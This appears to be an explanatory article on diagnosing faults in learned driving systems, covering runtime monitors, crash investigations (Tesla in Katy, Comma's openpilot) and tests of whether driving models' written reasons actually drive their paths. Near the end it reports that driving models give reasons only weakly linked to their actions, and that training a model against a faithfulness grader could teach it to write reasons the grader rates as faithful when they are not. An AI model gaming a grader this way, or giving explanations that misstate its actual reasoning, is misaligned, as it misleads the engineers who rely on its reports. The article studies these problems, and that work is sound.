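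Pomerleau suggested combining his monitors but didn't report testing the combination. *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning* (2023) supports the idea in two simulated robot tasks, fitting a nut and threading. A system that detected both unfamiliar situations and likely failures did better than one that detected either alone. Failure detection picked up small changes at critical moments that a check for unfamiliar situations could miss.

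### What an alarm reveals about the cause

Reconstruction error can show where an image is unfamiliar. When the right-hand line had a gap, ALVINN's autoencoder filled it in, and subtracting the redrawn image from the original made the gap stand out. At a fork, the redrawn image contained two overlapping roads. Pomerleau hoped other software could use such differences to recognise an exit or an intersection. But an unfamiliar object isn't necessarily the cause of a mistake, so an engineer would still have to paint over the object and see whether the steering changed.

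SRP's alarm gives less information about the cause of a failure. It can report separate scores for road users, the car and the road, but Liang and colleagues warn that these scores are not causal explanations. For example, the score for the car's own state could be high before a collision whether the policy missed a cyclist or misjudged the cyclist's speed.

The absence of an alarm can also be a clue. SelfOracle missed many more failures when the controller was faulty than when the weather was bad. If a car leaves the road and the reconstruction error has stayed low throughout, an engineer might look for a fault in the controller before looking for something unusual in the scene. This is only a starting point, because SelfOracle also missed some failures in bad weather.

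Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar scenes would have warned Pomerleau late. His vehicle used the grass to steer for four miles without serious trouble, in scenes much like those it had trained on. A monitor would have had little to detect until the bridge's barriers came into view, and by then the network was already responding to them.

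## What do crash records and a car's stated reasons reveal?

When no alarm sounds in time, engineers have to work backwards from what the car recorded. A good record includes camera video, speed, pedal and steering-wheel positions, the software's commands, and whether the driving system was engaged. The record can show who or what was controlling the car, but often not why a network produced a particular command.

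Suppose a car with a learned controller hits a parked police car without braking. At least five different faults could have led to the crash:

| Possible fault | Evidence that could show it |
|---|---|
| Glare or darkness hid the police car from the camera | Stored video |
| The network did not detect the police car | A replay of the video through the same network, with probes or edited images |
| The network detected it but planned to keep going | The planned path, and the same kind of replay |
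| The network planned to brake but the car did not | The commands, compared with the measured braking |
| The driver was pressing the accelerator | Pedal data |

A replay requires the exact version of the network and every input it received. Because an Alpamayo model starts each path from random noise, a replay can produce a different path unless the car stored the noise too. Engineers can instead replay the scene many times and count how often the model fails to brake.

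### The Tesla crash in Katy, Texas

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a woman inside. Fortune (2026) reports that the driver told police Tesla's self-driving software was on. The software, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver remains responsible. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Tesla's head of AI soon wrote on social media that the driver had overridden the software by pressing the accelerator all the way down.

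The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its first findings on 15 July. NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) supports part of each account. The driver had engaged the software, but data recovered from the car indicated that he then overrode it by fully pressing the accelerator. The car crashed at more than 70 miles per hour on a street with a limit of 30. Security video showed it going straight at a junction where the street ends and drivers must turn right.

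If the car was already going 70 miles per hour at the junction, no steering command could have prevented the crash. At that speed, a car whose tyres can sustain a sideways acceleration of 9.8 metres per second squared needs a curve with a radius of at least 100 metres, and a corner on a residential street is far tighter.

The findings don't show whether the software was still steering, what the car was doing before the driver pressed the pedal, or why he pressed it. They are also preliminary, as the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has opened its own investigation. Covering Katy News reports that the driver was already facing a manslaughter charge, filed on 1 July. The pedal data are a good reason not to blame the network for the car's speed.

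### Five crashes with Comma devices

The evidence is much less complete in NHTSA's inquiry into Comma, the company behind openpilot. Comma sells a device with cameras and a computer that owners attach to the windscreen of an ordinary car. The inquiry covers about 30,000 devices and five crashes, which killed three people and injured 11 others, according to *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026).

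NHTSA suspects that the devices did not adequately detect or respond to vehicles in the same lane that were stopped, moving slowly or merging. It has not found a defect. Carscoops' *NHTSA Is Probing An Aftermarket Self-Driving Device After Three Deaths* reports that the system was "powered on or engaged" in all five crashes, but a device can be on without controlling the car. The fullest account of the crashes, *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (2026) in the Chinese car-industry publication 汽车商业评论, notes that openpilot controls both steering and speed in some cars but only steering in others, where the manufacturer's cruise control does the braking.

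Three of the crashes show how much investigators still have to establish:

- In Missouri in September 2025, a Honda Accord hit a vehicle ahead at about 82 miles per hour. Honda cited a police report and court documents alleging that the driver had set the cruise control to 80 and fallen asleep. Comma's devices have a camera that watches for inattention, so investigators need to know whether it was working and what warnings it gave.
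- In Louisiana in February 2026, a Toyota RAV4 hit a parked emergency vehicle. Comma reported that the device appeared to be running software from another developer.
- In Utah in July 2026, a Toyota Corolla hit a stopped car at about 56 miles per hour.

IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026) reports that the Louisiana crash appears to match one described by state police, in which two passengers in the back of a RAV4 died. The police car was empty and had its warning lights on. The RAV4 was running FrogPilot, a modified version of openpilot. Comma publishes openpilot's code and lets owners install such versions, so two identical devices can behave differently. A fault that FrogPilot's developers introduced may be absent from the official version, but a fault in a part they left unchanged may affect every version with that part.

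Even if openpilot was controlling the speed, the network may not have been at fault. IT之家 reports that openpilot limits how hard it can brake by design. Suppose the limit were 3.5 metres per second squared. From 56 miles per hour, the car would need about 90 metres to stop, compared with 39 metres when braking at 8 metres per second squared. The network could detect a stopped car 60 metres ahead and call for full braking, and the car would still hit it. Comma's website warned that stationary vehicles in the same lane could affect its cruise control's performance, so the weakness was known in general terms before the inquiry.

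The inquiry began on 21 September 2026 and could end with no action, a deeper investigation or a recall. At the start of December, NHTSA's ten most recently opened investigations went back to 23 October and none concerned Comma, so the inquiry had probably not moved to the next stage.

### Missing records and an incomplete repair

Investigators can examine only the crashes they learn about. In its report on crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise system, the NTSB (2026) criticised the lack of federal requirements for recording data and found that manufacturers were not adequately aware of crashes involving such systems. Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio from a social media post two weeks later, according to Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*. Ford learned of another in Philadelphia after a month, when NTSB investigators called.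 Its cars already sent the company data on BlueCruise's performance, but Ford had not designed that service to report crashes.

CBT News reports on an inquiry into nine crashes in which Tesla's software failed to detect poor visibility or warn the driver in time. Tesla's update for the problem might have affected only three of the nine. The company told regulators during the inquiry that limitations in its data and labelling may have led to under-reporting. Engineers who study only the reported crashes may therefore misjudge how common a fault is and which conditions trigger it.

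Records made after a repair can also show that it was incomplete. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, updated its software by 17 November 2025 so that its cars would stay stopped for school buses with flashing red lights. A year later, NHTSA reported that most of the incidents it had identified came after the update, and opened a new inquiry to find the cause. The update clearly didn't remove every cause, but the count doesn't show that it made things worse, since Waymo's cars may have driven more or people may have reported incidents more often.

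### Explanations built into the decision

In Katy, investigators could check the driver's account against the car's data. Some driving systems now produce explanations of their own, and engineers can test these too. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, describe one such system, the Concept-Wrapper Network or CW-Net. Researchers at MIT and the self-driving company Motional added it to an existing planner, which chose a path in three steps:

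1. It received a list of nearby objects from separate software and generated 146 possible paths.
2. A network turned each path and its surroundings into a list of numbers.
3. A final layer scored each list by how closely the path resembled human driving, and the car took the path with the highest score.

CW-Net replaces the final layer with two new parts. The first converts each path's numbers into scores for eight or ten named concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist". The second ranks the paths using only those scores. The researchers trained the new parts to match human labels for the concepts and to choose the same paths as the original planner, and left the rest of the network unchanged. A screen in the car shows the concept scores for the chosen path as percentages.

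Kenny and colleagues call these explanations "causally faithful" because only the concept scores can affect the final ranking. But the scores may carry more information than the concept names suggest. The training method appears to give all 146 paths in a scene the same labels. In a scene with a stopped vehicle, a perfect classifier would then give the braking path and the path that keeps going the same score, and the final layer couldn't choose between them. The differences in score that decide the ranking must therefore come from something the concept names don't describe. For example, the braking path might score 0.7 for "approaching stopped vehicle" and the other 0.4, although the same vehicle is ahead in both cases.

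This may be why CW-Net performed within 1 per cent of the original planner in simulation even though its concepts were often wrong. On average, only 23 per cent of the concepts it detected were present, though it found 77 per cent of those that were. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* calls the explanations accurate, which fits poorly with the 23 per cent figure. The researchers argue that a badly recognised concept can still be useful because it may reveal something the planner hasn't learned.

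#### Three surprises on a test track

The researchers tested CW-Net in a real car on a private track. In one test, the car kept stopping beside a traffic cone, and the safety driver blamed the cone. The score for "approaching stopped vehicle" rose just before each stop, although no vehicle was there. When the researchers removed the cone, the car still stopped in the same place. This ruled out the cone as the cause but didn't show what the planner had mistaken for a vehicle. Lowering that score inside the network and checking whether the car drove on would test the explanation more directly.

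In another test, the car stopped shortly before a passenger pickup zone. The driver thought the zone had caused the stop, but CW-Net gave a high score to "close to another vehicle". When the driver moved the car away from some parked vehicles, the score fell and the car drove on. This test is weaker evidence, partly because moving the car changed its whole view. The team also used a different version of CW-Net, which computed the concept scores alongside the original final layer, so they had no effect on the decision.

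The cyclist test revealed the most serious fault. The car stopped safely every time, but the score for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1 per cent. The safety driver noticed the low score and began the tests at lower speeds. The team later found that the planner was not set up to receive information about cyclists. It had chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist, and a separate emergency system had stopped the car. Without the low score, an engineer could easily have assumed from the safe stops that the planner was working.

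Kenny and colleagues then showed recordings of the three track tests to nine Motional staff and 30 members of the public. Eight of the nine staff and 27 of the 30 members of the public understood the car's behaviour better after seeing the explanations. In a further study, 100 people watched recordings from public roads in Las Vegas, where a human drove while CW-Net ran in the background. When the planner did something surprising, people who saw the explanations were better at predicting what it would do in changed circumstances, by about 0.6 standard deviations. The explanations made no significant difference when its behaviour was unsurprising.

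These studies measured how well people understood the car, not whether engineers found faults faster. The planner was also easy to improve. One of the researchers describes it in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) as an earlier experimental version with "notable gaps".

### Reasons written before the path

CW-Net can report only concepts that people have labelled in advance. NVIDIA's Alpamayo models output their reasons as a sentence, which can influence the component that generates the path. NVIDIA's *Which self-driving car AI models can generate a written explanation* (2026) presents these explanations as a way to make the model transparent and audit its safety.

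Developers usually evaluate a driving model that explains its decisions in text by comparing the text with reference answers and the model's path with the one a human drove. Good scores on both don't show that the text affected the path. According to *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning in driving models, some models produce the text and the path from the same visual information, so the text may only rationalise a decision it did not influence.

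Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested this in four models, including Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5. They kept the camera images the same, changed the text the model had written, and had it generate a new path. If the original text were "Stop for the pedestrian on the crossing", the changes would look like this:

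| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Same meaning, new words | "A person is crossing, so come to a halt" |
| Decision reversed | "Nobody is crossing, so keep going" |
| Decision rewritten by another language model | "Turn left to avoid the pedestrian" |
| Decision taken from another scene | "Speed up to follow the car ahead" |
| Meaningless filler | A row of full stops |
| Text deleted | Nothing |

A path might shift slightly after any change of wording, so the researchers subtracted the effect of the version with the same meaning:

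effect of meaning = shift after the changed decision − shift after the reworded text.

For example, if reversing the decision moved the path by 0.5 metres and rewording it moved the path by 0.3 metres, the change in meaning would account for 0.2 metres. The researchers also measured how far the path moved when the model received blank camera images. Across the models and two driving datasets, changing the meaning had a small effect by comparison.

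*CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports an even weaker link between a model's stated reason and its planned path. It hid different inputs from the models and found that the paths depended mainly on the images and the car's past motion. In Alpamayo 1.5, the written reason had no measurable effect in any version of the test. In OpenREAD, it had a small effect, but only when the images were missing. The paper attributes this to current models producing the text in parallel with the path. That explanation doesn't quite fit the models Manalu and colleagues tested, whose design lets the text influence the path, though the influence seems small.

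These results mean that an engineer can't assume the sentence caused the braking, or that correcting a wrong sentence would correct the driving. A weak effect isn't necessarily bad for driving, though. If a pedestrian is on the crossing and someone changes the text to "keep going", the car should ignore the text. The original sentence may also have been correct, because the path component can detect the same pedestrian in the images. Blanking every camera is also so drastic that the effect of almost any other change would look small in comparison.

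#### Removing the object named in the reason

In a second experiment, Manalu and colleagues used image-editing software to remove the object a model had named as the reason for its action, along with the object's shadows and reflections, from the camera images. The model then wrote a new reason and generated a new path. They prepared edited images for 157 objects named by Alpamayo 1.5, 164 by Alpamayo-R1 and 104 by a third model, AutoVLA.

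If a model's stated reason for stopping is a pedestrian, removing the pedestrian from the images should change both the reason and the path. If only the reason changes, the car may have been stopping for something else. If only the path changes, the pedestrian mattered, but the reason given after the edit is out of date. Even when both change, the test can't show that the reason caused the new path, because the edited images could have changed each one separately. The researchers concluded from the two experiments together that the models' reasons were only weakly linked to their driving.

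A car's driving can also change while its stated reasons stay the same, so an engineer who reads only the reasons can miss a fault. *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) describes an earlier test in which small changes to the images altered Alpamayo-R1's driving, sometimes enough to cause a collision, but not its stated reasons.

Training might strengthen the link between a model's stated reasons and its driving. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes a reinforcement-learning method that rewards a model for predicting an accurate path and for giving reasons that a second model, called Pinocchio, rates as faithful. The researchers trained the model on American driving and tested it on about 20,000 recorded scenes from Germany, using Google's Gemini to help measure faithfulness. A model trained this way could learn to write reasons that other models rate as faithful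 even when they aren't. Changing the text or the scene, as Manalu and colleagues did, would be a better check.

### Using stated reasons to find faults

Even an unreliable reason can help with debugging because it suggests what to test. When OmniDreams turned a red light green, for instance, a sentence from Alpamayo about a green light would have given engineers a reason to check the simulator's images. Written reasons are also easy to search. An engineer could look through thousands of drives for cases where the text mentions a pedestrian but the car doesn't slow down, then examine the video and replay the network.

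A plausible reason can lead investigators to stop looking too early. In the cyclist test, the obvious explanation for the safe stops was wrong, and a written reason such as "stopping for the cyclist" would have made it more convincing. The low concept score was useful because it conflicted with what the car did, so the team checked the planner's inputs to find out why.

A stated reason is also unlikely to include a spurious feature. If ALVINN had produced written reasons learned from human drivers, they would probably have described following the lane, since drivers don't say that they steer by the size of a patch of grass. Removing the objects named in those reasons wouldn't have exposed the fault either, because the grass wouldn't have been among them.
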